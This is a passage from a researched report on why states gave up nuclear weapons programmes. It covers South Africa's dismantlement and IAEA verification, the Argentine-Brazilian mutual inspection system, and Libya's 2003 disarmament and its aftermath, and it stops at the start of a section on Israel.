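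A less flattering explanation is that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black one. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, treats this as one of the three main explanations, along with the vanished threat and the wish to join the Western democracies. De Klerk never gave it as a reason, and Stumpf denied it, saying he never had the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would use the bombs irresponsibly. But Stumpf then asked how anyone would have handed the bombs over, and whether the world would have accepted Mandela with nuclear weapons, so he still treated the coming change of government as a reason to get rid of them.

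Others were more direct. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, called the prospect of an ANC government with nuclear weapons "an important reason" for dismantling them, and worried about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. According to a foreign ministry note of 17 November 1989, the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted South Africa to join the NPT quickly because the ANC might take power. The note was written in the month of the cabinet's decision, so it is better evidence than a later recollection, but it concerns the treaty and gives officials' views, not de Klerk's.

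MacKinnon reports that Möser found no evidence for this motive in the archives or in his interviews, and criticises him for paying little attention to the ANC's position. Möser's verdict seems too strong if it covers everyone in the government, given Barnard's statement and the 1989 note, which both appear in Möser's earlier article with van Wyk. It holds up better as a claim about de Klerk. The government also left the weapons uranium in the country, where the ANC inherited it, though under international inspection and without the bombs.

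Liberman found partial support for explanations based on security, bureaucratic interests and international pressure, but concluded that the South African case was not enough to decide between them. The bureaucratic explanation seems weakest for the dismantlement, since politicians made the decision and the organisations with the most to lose gave way. The other two are compatible. Peace meant South Africa could do without the bomb, and the wish to end the country's isolation gave de Klerk a reason to act before he began negotiating the end of white rule.

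### Checking a programme that had already ended

The IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium, including the material from the dismantled bombs. Much of the documentation was gone. On 17 March 1993, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the remaining weapons documents, and they finished the day before his speech.

The enrichment plant's records survived, however. The rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years, but it had kept about fifteen years' worth. Inspectors reconstructed the plant's operations with hand calculators. They took samples of the documents to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper and found the documents genuine.

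With these records, inspectors could draw up a material balance for all the uranium-235 that had passed through the plant. The main difficulty was the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. It filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 in total than the enriched product did, but the operators had never measured it accurately because it was worth so little. If the cylinders held 1,000 kg of uranium-235, a 5 percent measurement error would be 50 kg, more than the first bomb contained.

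The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) acknowledged that the first balance did not add up. Inspectors went back through thousands of records and narrowed the gap. They also used records of breakdowns, running times and electricity consumption to work out how much the plant could have made. In September 1993 the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that both results agreed with South Africa's declaration.

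Some evidence of the weapons also survived. Armscor's records of the enriched uranium it had received and returned matched those of the Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa had also kept some damaged parts and the logbooks showing which parts went into each bomb, and inspectors compared the serial numbers. Afterwards the inspectors had truckloads of the remaining papers burned in the desert so that nobody could use them to build another bomb. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Vastrap test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

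The result depended heavily on South African cooperation. In 1992, before the disclosure, an IAEA team visited Vastrap and saw a large metal building that officials described as an air force store and workshop. The building matches the shed that Armscor put up over one of the test shafts in the late 1980s. The team reported no evidence of nuclear testing, and South Africa had in fact never carried out a test there. The team also reported no sign that the list of nuclear facilities was incomplete, although the bomb factory was not on it. The factory no longer held nuclear material, so accounting for material could not reveal its former use.

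Some uncertainty remained after 1993. Cochran's calculation had a margin of error of 53 kg, about the amount in one bomb, so it could not by itself rule out a missing bomb's worth. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons work. According to Kelley, it also barred inspectors from asking about foreign suppliers or delivery systems. The balance for a second, larger plant that made reactor fuel was still unresolved, and Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that checks on its output continued. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002. In 2010, nineteen years after South Africa joined the NPT, the IAEA concluded that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country.

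The agency then lost much of its own evidence. In 2004, staff looked for the detailed records of the 1993 visits and found almost none. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

### What South Africa kept

South Africa melted down the uranium from its bombs but kept it. The state nuclear company still stores highly enriched uranium at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. It has neither diluted this stock nor sent it to the United States, according to an official answer on the parliamentary monitoring site People's Assembly. The IAEA monitors the stock around the clock with cameras and instruments. MacKinnon notes that ANC governments have kept the uranium despite American efforts to get them to give it up. The minister responsible confirmed in 2024 that the stock still existed and said its enrichment level was classified, according to Creamer Media's *South Africa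 still owns highly enriched uranium, report says*. BusinessTech puts the amount left from the weapons at roughly 220 kg, enough for four devices like South Africa's first.

The knowledge of how to build the weapons also remained. About 1,000 people had worked on the programme over its lifetime, and many had to find other jobs. A 1993 law made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear weapons, but that year Kelley found the former bomb factory making a kind of magnet used in enrichment centrifuges. He suspects this work may have helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. He also thinks Somchem, an explosives and missile plant near Cape Town, had more of the skills needed for an advanced weapon than the laboratory built to design one.

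South Africa also kept its right to enrich uranium, since the NPT allows enrichment under safeguards. The larger plant kept making reactor fuel until March 1995, when it closed because its product cost too much. Scientists continued to develop laser enrichment in the building where the uranium for the bombs had been made.

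## How did Argentina and Brazil end their programmes together?

Argentina and Brazil never had a bomb, but each began secret work on enriching uranium in the late 1970s, when generals ruled both countries. Unlike South Africa, which disarmed alone and admitted it only afterwards, they opened their programmes to each other. By the end of the 1980s their presidents had toured each other's secret plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspectorate. They joined the NPT only later.

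Much of the evidence comes from *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* by Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015). It records a 2012 meeting in Rio de Janeiro where historians questioned former Argentine and Brazilian officials with declassified documents in front of them. The editors warn that the officials tended to remember the cooperation as smoother than it was.

### What each country had

Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter atoms cross slightly more easily. Argentine officials called the plant a response to American policy. A 1978 US law blocked nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear work, and President Jimmy Carter's administration withheld enriched uranium for a reactor Argentina had sold to Peru. Argentina also had a reprocessing facility at Ezeiza,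 near Buenos Aires.

Brazil had expected to get enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany, but Carter persuaded the Germans to withhold it. In 1979 Brazil began a secret "parallel programme" under the armed forces. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, staff and budgets. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) attributes this arrangement to rivalry over money, not to any strategic plan. The programme acquired centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe and small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China. Its core funding came from a deal with Iraq, which supplied oil in exchange for uranium concentrate.

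The navy wanted a reactor for submarines, argued against weapons, and won the struggle for control of the programme. The air force drilled two large shafts at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that the shafts were for testing nuclear explosives. Brazil told Argentina that they were for storing nuclear waste, and kept denying that it had a test site until 1990. That year President Fernando Collor sealed a shaft at Cachimbo, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons* (2025).

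### Did either state decide to build a bomb?

Brazilian journalists often treat Brazil's bomb project as fact. Silva and Kawaguti (2026), in *Bomba, urânio e submarino nuclear*, write that Brazil ran a secret project to deter regional threats such as Argentina, and that it ended with the 1988 constitution. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Nuclear Bomb Proposal Gains Senate Attention as Global Tensions Rise* describes a secret military programme that ended only when Brazil joined the NPT in 1998.

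Mallea and colleagues disagree. They find that the Brazilian officers who wanted a weapon were few and isolated and never won political support. The CIA also eventually reported that neither country had a weapons programme, although it saw strong incentives for both to start one. In a September 1982 estimate, quoted in Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), US intelligence analysts still warned that if one country in the region built a nuclear device, another might rush to get its own.

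It is easier to argue that Argentina had no weapons programme than that Brazil had none. Some Argentine officers discussed what nuclear weapons could do for them after Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, but they were about to lose power. Brazil is harder to judge because it dug a test shaft, which neither a power station nor a submarine needs. Spektor concludes that the parallel programme was aiming for low-level enrichment, but he says that documents about it are scarce. The lack of a written order to build a bomb is therefore weaker evidence that there was no weapons programme in Brazil than it is in Sweden, where historians have had access to the defence research archives.

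This evidence suggests that Argentina at most explored the option of building a nuclear weapon. In Brazil, part of the air force seems to have prepared for a test, although no government had decided to build a weapon. Until 1990, both countries also claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions" for civil engineering, and a device made for that purpose would also work as a bomb. The two countries gave up the option of building a weapon, along with the secrecy that had led other governments to suspect they were doing more.

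### From a river dispute to presidential visits

In the 1970s, the worst quarrel between Argentina and Brazil was over the water of the Paraná river, where Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam a few kilometres upstream from Argentina. Argentine diplomats took their objections as far as the United Nations. Between 1967 and 1979, Argentina and Brazil tried four times to draft a nuclear agreement and failed each time.

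Argentina and Brazil settled the river dispute in 1979. Argentina accepted the dam, and Brazil let Argentina sign the treaty governing the use of the river. General João Figueiredo, who became Brazil's president that year, had lived in Argentina as a child while his family was in exile, and he wanted the dispute settled within his first year. In May 1980 he made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president since 1935, and he and the Argentine leader, General Jorge Videla, signed a nuclear cooperation accord. It provided for exchanges of technical information and materials but not inspections.

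Chile and Britain were more pressing enemies for Argentina than Brazil was. Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978, and in 1982 it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which retook them. The defeat discredited Argentina's ruling generals and forced them to hold an election, though it might have convinced another government that it needed a bomb. Brazil had not condoned the invasion, but it supported Argentina's claim to the islands and saw American help for Britain as a sign that South American states would have to rely more on themselves.

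In November 1983, weeks before leaving office, the Argentine military government announced that it could enrich uranium. It had told Brazil's president beforehand in a personal letter. The newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. But a Brazilian diplomat in Buenos Aires examined the power supply around the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant and concluded that it was too small to run the plant's compressors for enrichment on any significant scale. Brazil's nuclear establishment sped up its own enrichment work, but the Brazilian government did not treat the plant as a military threat.

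The next proposals failed. In 1984 Brazil's foreign ministry informally suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but the ministry found no support elsewhere in the Brazilian government and had to withdraw the idea. In March 1985 Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's recently elected president, proposed mutual inspections, which Brazil refused. That October, Brazilian military planes twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

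Alfonsín tried again in November 1985, when he first met Brazil's new civilian president, José Sarney, at Foz do Iguaçu. He offered to visit the Itaipu dam immediately to show that Argentina considered the quarrel over. Brazil still rejected inspections but agreed to a joint working group on nuclear matters. Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, opposed a return invitation because he feared it would lead to demands for more openness. Sarney overruled him, and in April 1988 Alfonsín visited the enrichment plant at Iperó, near São Paulo.

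Brazil had announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium too, after Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín in person. Ricupero thought the news helped because Brazil's nuclear establishment would not accept limits while Argentina was ahead. He thought that once Brazil had caught up, it was easier for both countries to stop where they were.

The officials who met in 2012 played down the alarm over Cachimbo. Roberto Ornstein, who had handled international affairs for Argentina's nuclear commission, recalled only "some bewilderment". But at a 1996 workshop, closer to the events, nobody challenged the view that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. Either way, Argentina decided not to make a public issue of the shafts.

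### How the joint inspectorate works

In November 1990 Collor and Carlos Menem, Alfonsín's successor, agreed on a common system of accounting for all nuclear material in both countries. On 18 July 1991 their governments signed a treaty that renounced nuclear explosives and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system.

ABACC uses the same kind of bookkeeping as the IAEA, but Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. The inspectors know what to look for because their own countries have similar plants, and their governments have a direct interest in what they find. Neither country can easily complain that the other is asking too much, because any rule relaxed for one would be relaxed for both.

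The weakness of this arrangement is that two friendly neighbours might agree to overlook each other's secrets. The Quadripartite Agreement reduces that risk by involving the IAEA. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed it on 13 December 1991, and it took effect on 4 March 1994, according to the IAEA. The IAEA has to take ABACC's findings into account, as Marco Marzo of ABACC explained in an interview with CPDCS, but it also carries out inspections and draws its own conclusions.

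ABACC has outlasted many changes of government. CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy institute, attributes this to ABACC's independence from the foreign ministries, its stable technical staff, its equal treatment of the two countries, and their shared interest in avoiding an arms race.

### Why mutual inspection came before the treaty

Argentina and Brazil objected to the NPT because it let five countries keep their weapons while subjecting everyone else to inspection. They could accept inspection by each other because both took on the same duties.

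The idea of mutual inspections came partly from Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois. In August 1977 he travelled to both capitals to propose that the two countries inspect each other without joining the NPT. Brazil's foreign minister dismissed the plan at once, but Argentina's military government liked it and raised it with Brazil repeatedly in the following years. American diplomats also came to support it once they saw that pressure on the two countries was not working. The United States later paid for some of the joint training in nuclear accounting.

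Both governments also saw cooperation as protection against outside pressure. Spektor writes that they feared American export restrictions more than each other. If they could show that they were not racing to build a bomb, other countries would have less reason to cut off their access to technology.

Mutual inspection then made the treaties much easier to accept. By 1994 inspectors from the neighbouring country and the IAEA were already checking each country's plants, so joining the treaties revealed little that was still secret. Menem and Collor had both come to office promising to repair their countries' economies, and suspicion about nuclear plans was discouraging foreign investors. In 1994 both countries brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, fully into force for themselves. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995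 and Brazil in 1998. Like Sweden, both had decided against nuclear weapons before joining.

### Did democracy cause the reversal?

The dates only partly fit the common explanation that civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil ended nuclear weapons programmes started under military rule. The Washington Institute's *The Prospects for Nuclear 'Roll Back' in Iran* (2004), for example, states that both countries abandoned their programmes after the transition to civilian rule.

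| Date | Step | Government in Argentina | Government in Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | River agreement | Military | Military |
| May 1980 | Nuclear cooperation accord | Military | Military |
| November 1983 | Argentina tells Brazil about Pilcaniyeu, then announces it | Military | Military |
| November 1985 | Joint nuclear working group | Elected | Civilian, not directly elected |
| July 1987 – November 1988 | Presidents visit Pilcaniyeu, Iperó and Ezeiza | Elected | Civilian, not directly elected |
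| November 1990 | Common accounting system | Elected | Elected |
| 1991 | ABACC and the Quadripartite Agreement | Elected | Elected |

Mallea and colleagues conclude that cooperation began under the dictatorships and that democracy deepened it. The generals settled the river dispute, signed the nuclear accord and began warning each other before an announcement. But they also built the secret plants, and no foreign president saw one until civilians governed both countries, so democracy may well explain why the two countries opened the plants.

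Civilian rule did not produce openness by itself. Sarney's government turned down mutual inspections and denied the purpose of the Cachimbo shafts. Sarney became president only because Tancredo Neves, the civilian chosen by Brazil's congress, died before taking office. Former officials thought Neves would have moved more slowly, since he distrusted Argentina more and cared less about foreign policy. Sarney was politically weak at home and used his friendship with Alfonsín to gain authority over his armed forces.

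The low level of threat probably mattered more than the type of government. Neither country thought the other was close to a bomb, so each could wait when bad news arrived. Neither had an ally's nuclear protection, but Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, quotes the political scientist Etel Solingen's finding that this lack played no role in their decisions.

### What remains unsettled

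Neither country has adopted the IAEA's voluntary Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. One reason is the old complaint about unequal treatment. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) reports that many South American governments hesitate to accept new obligations while the nuclear-weapon states make so little progress on disarmament. Brazil also has technology to protect, since it still enriches uranium and its navy is still working on the submarine reactor it began under the parallel programme.

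The submarine's fuel is unusually hard to inspect. Inspectors cannot measure it while the submarine is at sea, and measuring it on land could reveal military secrets. The Rio Times reports that Brazil wants to enrich uranium to as much as 20 percent for the submarine. Natural uranium has about 14,000 atoms of uranium-238 for every 100 of uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment, only 400 of those 14,000 remain, so most of the work of making weapons-grade material is already done.

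Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows Brazil to use nuclear material for propulsion under "special procedures", as long as none of it goes into explosives. Brazil proposed such procedures in May 2022, and the IAEA answered that November with a plan for checks that would protect classified information. The IAEA's *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024) reports that inspectors are already checking the design of a prototype reactor on land. In September 2024 they tested a way to do this without exposing sensitive details. Shimizu (2025) said in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* that the talks had accelerated, but the two sides have yet to settle the procedures, which must then go to the agency's Board.

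Other governments are watching because the terms could set a precedent. Australia, another non-nuclear-weapon state, plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. InDepthNews reports fears that South Korea and Japan might follow, and that naval fuel could become a loophole in the NPT. There is still time to agree on the rules, as *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that Brazil's first nuclear-powered submarine is now due in 2038, thirteen years late.

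Some Brazilian politicians have meanwhile begun to talk about a bomb. In September 2025 the minister of mines and energy, Alexandre Silveira, said that Brazil might one day need nuclear weapons for its defence. His ministry then clarified that Brazil's nuclear activities were peaceful, Zona Militar reported. In August 2026 Renan Santos, a presidential candidate, argued that Brazil needed nuclear weapons to be taken seriously by the great powers. Penteado and Moreira (2026) report in *Renan defende arma nuclear por "soberania" e contra "cobiça" sobre o Brasil* that he was prepared to disregard both the treaties and the constitution, which allows only peaceful nuclear activities.

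Santos was the only candidate to propose nuclear weapons, and he conceded that Brazil could not have them within ten years. *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (Gallas, 2026) quotes the historian Carlo Patti, who thinks Brazil has no bomb because it has never faced a serious foreign threat. Public opinion also seems to depend on whether there is a threat. In a 2024 survey by the polling institute Datafolha, reported by The Rio Times, 47 percent of Brazilians would support building a bomb only if another country threatened Brazil. Support fell to 27 percent if the United States promised to protect Brazil.

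## Why did Libya give up its programme, and what did other governments learn from its fate?

Unlike Argentina and Brazil, Libya was already in the NPT when it did most of its secret nuclear work. Muammar Gaddafi, who seized power in 1969, tried to buy a finished bomb from China in 1970 and later approached Pakistan and India, but none of them would sell. Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 because the Soviet Union made this a condition of supplying a research reactor. In December 2003 Gaddafi gave up his weapons programme in a deal with the United States and Britain. Less than eight years later, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

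### What Libya bought

Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate, a powder, from Niger. Centrifuges can enrich uranium only after it has been converted into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Libya bought a conversion plant from a Japanese company in 1986 but never operated it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The plant's design left out the last step, making the gas, so Libya imported about two tonnes of the gas in 2000 and 2001. If the uranium in the gas was natural, it contained less than 10 kg of uranium-235, well under half the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb.

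A foreign expert spent about a decade trying to build centrifuges in Libya and never produced one that worked. In 1995 Libya turned to the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, which delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997. Libya then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) puts the price at $100 million to $200 million and the planned output at enough uranium for several weapons a year. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but Libya never received the rotors, the parts that spin. The network also supplied documents on designing and making a weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had started work on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not have designed or made the components.

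The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, blames the programme's failure on the way Gaddafi governed. He had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s to keep power for himself, which left nobody able to plan or check a complicated project. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who often did not come to work but were too few for the government to dismiss. Egyptian scientists hired to fill the gap went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the reactor's cooling pipes.

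IAEA inspectors thought that in late 2003 Libya was still three to four years from starting its enrichment plant. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq Matuq, the head of the programme, both said Libya had been five years from a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer considers this estimate unrealistic, but the two men may have believed it.

### Negotiating and buying at the same time

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyan agents, and the UN imposed sanctions in 1992 when Libya refused to hand them over. The United States also had its own sanctions on Libya and had wanted Gaddafi out of power since the 1980s.

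In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to suspend the UN sanctions if Libya sent the Lockerbie suspects to the Netherlands for trial under Scottish law. The American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999. At secret talks the next month it offered to end the programmes, according to the American negotiator Martin Indyk, whom Jentleson and Whytock quote in *Who "Won" Libya?* The Americans did not take up the offer because the victims' families wanted Lockerbie settled first and intelligence reports showed no urgent danger from Libyan weapons.

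Libya kept buying nuclear equipment throughout these contacts, which Braut-Hegghammer interprets as a hedge in case the talks failed.

| Date | Talks | Nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Libya signals that it will discuss its weapons, and Washington insists on settling Lockerbie first | The foreign expert leaves without having built a working centrifuge |
| 1995–1997 | Gaddafi signals that he will settle Lockerbie | Libya returns to Khan and receives its first centrifuges |
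| 1999 | Libya offers to end its weapons programmes | Libya continues to deal with Khan |
| 2000 | The United States suspends the talks | Libya tests a centrifuge and receives two advanced ones |
| 2001–2002 | Talks resume after the 11 September attacks | Libya receives weapon documents and large shipments of parts |
| March 2003 | Libya approaches British intelligence | Libya is still waiting for most of its order |

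### The seizure of the BBC China

In March 2003, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's foreign intelligence service, approached British intelligence, saying they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, Tobey (2017) reconstructs the events that followed, using interviews with nine former officials. Tobey worked on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, so he was writing partly about his own colleagues' success.

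American and British intelligence officers met the Libyans in April, May and August without agreeing on inspections. In September Gaddafi met the officers in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He said he wanted to "clean the file", but he would accept only "visits" by experts and did not say when they could take place.

American agents inside Khan's network then learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In early October the ship docked at Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers whose papers listed "used machine parts". On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began, and they agreed to let in a team of experts that month.

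The Libyans still hid much of the nuclear work from this first team. In November the Americans gave Kusa a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the enrichment plant. When the experts returned in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over the weapon documents. Negotiators met in London on 16 December to settle what Gaddafi would say in public, and on 19 December Libya's foreign minister announced the end of the programme.

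### Removal and verification

In January 2004, an American transport aircraft flew the uranium gas and the most important centrifuge parts out of Libya. In March, a ship took the bulkier items, including the conversion plant and 38 tons of special steel.

The IAEA had inspected Libya's declared facilities since 1980, but American and British intelligence had exposed the secret ones. The agency's Board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement "over an extended period of time", in a resolution circulated by the United Nations (2004). Inspectors then spent more than four years checking Libya's account of its past nuclear work. Libya gave them more access than either its safeguards agreement or the Additional Protocol required. In September 2008 the IAEA declared the open questions "no longer outstanding". It could not reconstruct everything because Libya had kept few documents. It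 described several of Libya's statements only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when nothing contradicts a state's account but there is too little information to confirm it.

Kerr notes that Libya faced no special limits on civilian nuclear work after it gave up its weapons programme. Gaddafi did cheat on another part of the deal by hiding several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which the government that replaced him found in 2011.

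### Why Gaddafi gave up the programme

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq. Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But the Libyans had shown the experts their most secret work before the capture. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of the negotiations, finds that the capture nearly wrecked the deal. Gaddafi suggested postponing the announcement because he feared that the Americans would come for him next, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had to reassure him by telephone.

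The wider claim that Gaddafi feared an American attack is harder to dismiss. Libya made its approach in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, and it had never before let foreigners see its secret sites. But the Iraq war cannot explain why Libya wanted a deal, because it had already offered to discuss its weapons in 1992 and 1999. Blair's government had also sent emissaries to Gaddafi in 2002, as Miller reports in *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*. Libya's foreign minister recalled that Bush had threatened in 2001 to destroy Libya's weapons if Gaddafi did not give them up, yet Libya went on buying for two more years.

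Sanctions better explain why the talks began. By 2003 Libya's oil output had fallen to half its 1970s peak, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, partly because the country could not get investment and equipment. Gaddafi had also survived a coup attempt and an Islamist revolt, and reformers around him argued that a better economy would protect him more than a bomb would. The United States had made clear that it would lift its sanctions only when Libya ended its weapons programmes. But Libya had placed its largest nuclear order while those sanctions were in force, so economic pressure alone does not explain the timing either.

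Gaddafi probably thought he was giving up something valuable when he ended Libya's nuclear programme. Libya was still paying for centrifuges in the programme's last years, and the men closest to him said they had expected results. Some Libyan officials told Braut-Hegghammer that the programme didn't amount to much and that Libya got a lot for it. They were right about its condition, but that is a weak explanation of Gaddafi's decision.

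*They Will Laugh at Us* adds that Gaddafi had to believe a confession would not be used against him. He had warned his foreign minister that the West would document Libya's weapons and then use them against him, as it had used Saddam's. This fear would explain why the handling of the BBC China seizure mattered. John Bolton, an American official who did not know about the talks, planned a press conference about it, and the head of the CIA stopped him. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack.

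Saif al-Islam had reason to present the decision as a result of trust rather than surrender. The seizure also left Libya with much less to hide, which would have pushed it towards confessing whether or not Gaddafi felt reassured. The wish to end sanctions best explains why Libya kept returning to the talks, and the exposure of its purchases best explains why it finally told the truth. The war in Iraq probably made further delay look more dangerous.

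### What Libya received

The United States began easing its sanctions in early 2004 and had lifted most of them by that September, according to Jentleson and Whytock. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism that June. In 2007 Libya won a seat on the UN Security Council. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) called the country a model for ending a weapons programme without removing the government.

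By December 2004 Gaddafi was already complaining that Libya had received too little, and he said that North Korea and Iran had asked him what he got for disarming. Libyan officials interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Libya had asked for a security guarantee but had not received one. The closest it got was a joint letter with Britain, signed in June 2006, in which each country promised not to use force against the other's territory or political independence.

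In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces moved to crush them. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians on 17 March, and two days later the United States, Britain and France began air strikes, which NATO soon took over. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

The 2003 bargain hardly came up when President Barack Obama and his advisers debated the intervention. Obama recalled only that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons. *They Will Laugh at Us* concludes that the American and British governments broke their word, which Britain had given in writing. Their defenders could answer that nobody had promised to let Gaddafi attack his own people. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said that one of his father's biggest worries in 2003 was that Western powers might support a popular uprising once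 Libya had disarmed.

### What North Korea and Iran said

North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first air strikes that Libya's disarmament had "turned out to be a mode of aggression". Its state news agency said in 2016 that Saddam and Gaddafi had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi in March 2011 for handing over his equipment like a child pleased with a piece of chocolate. He said that Iran had instead increased its nuclear efforts, the Stimson Center reports. Two years later, Iranian hard-liners were still citing Libya as a reason to concede nothing in nuclear talks, according to Common Dreams (2013). Cirincione, who had helped to present Libya as a model, told Connecticut Public's *Giving Up Nuclear Weapons* that Kim Jong Un had learned that "if you give up your weapons, America will kill you".

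These statements are better evidence of how governments justify their programmes than of why they have them. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, when Gaddafi was still receiving rewards for disarming. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, four years after Khamenei's speech, but it kept its enrichment plants, whereas Libya had given up its whole weapons programme.

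A good objection to this lesson is that Gaddafi had no bomb to give up, and keeping the programme might not have produced one by 2011. The United States and Britain already knew about it, so he would have faced continued sanctions and perhaps an attack while he tried to finish the plant. His hidden chemical munitions did not stop the intervention, though a working nuclear weapon might well have, as Braut-Hegghammer also suggests. Gaddafi's fate is therefore a stronger warning to a government that has a bomb, or nearly has one, than to one that has only centrifuge parts.

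### The commitment problem

Libya faced what political scientists call a commitment problem. Two sides that would both gain from a bargain may still fail to make it, because one of them could benefit from breaking it later and cannot prove that it won't.

Disarmament deals are especially prone to broken promises because the two sides deliver at different times. Libya's most important equipment left within weeks, while the benefits depended on how foreign governments behaved for years afterwards. Once the equipment was gone, Libya could no longer threaten to resume work if those governments broke their promises. No court could enforce the bargain, and by 2011 Bush and Blair, who had made it with Gaddafi, were out of office.

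Whether a ruler agrees to disarm can depend heavily on trust. Suppose he values an end to sanctions at 30 and staying in power at 100. If he thinks disarming raises his risk of losing power by 20 percentage points, his expected loss is 20, which is less than the 30 he gains, so he should accept. If he thinks the increase is 40 points, he should refuse. Threatening him makes refusal worse for him, but it can also make him more afraid of what will happen once he has disarmed. Gaddafi's hesitation after Saddam's capture fits this pattern.

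The other governments that gave up their programmes depended less on such promises. South Africa disarmed after the war on its borders had ended. Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment plants and inspected each other, so either could respond if the other cheated. Written assurances are a weaker safeguard, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed.

A government can also protect itself by disarming only partly. Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich suggest that isolated states may now insist on keeping the means to restart their programmes, which would leave more countries close to building a bomb. This protection is also limited. When the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Iran still had its plants and could respond by enriching more uranium, but Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025.

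## Why did Israel, India and Pakistan build weapons outside the treaty?

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so unlike Libya, they did not violate it by working on nuclear weapons. Each had fought wars with its neighbours, and none had a promise of protection that it trusted. The United States opposed all three programmes at first but later tolerated them.

### Israel and the reactor at Dimona

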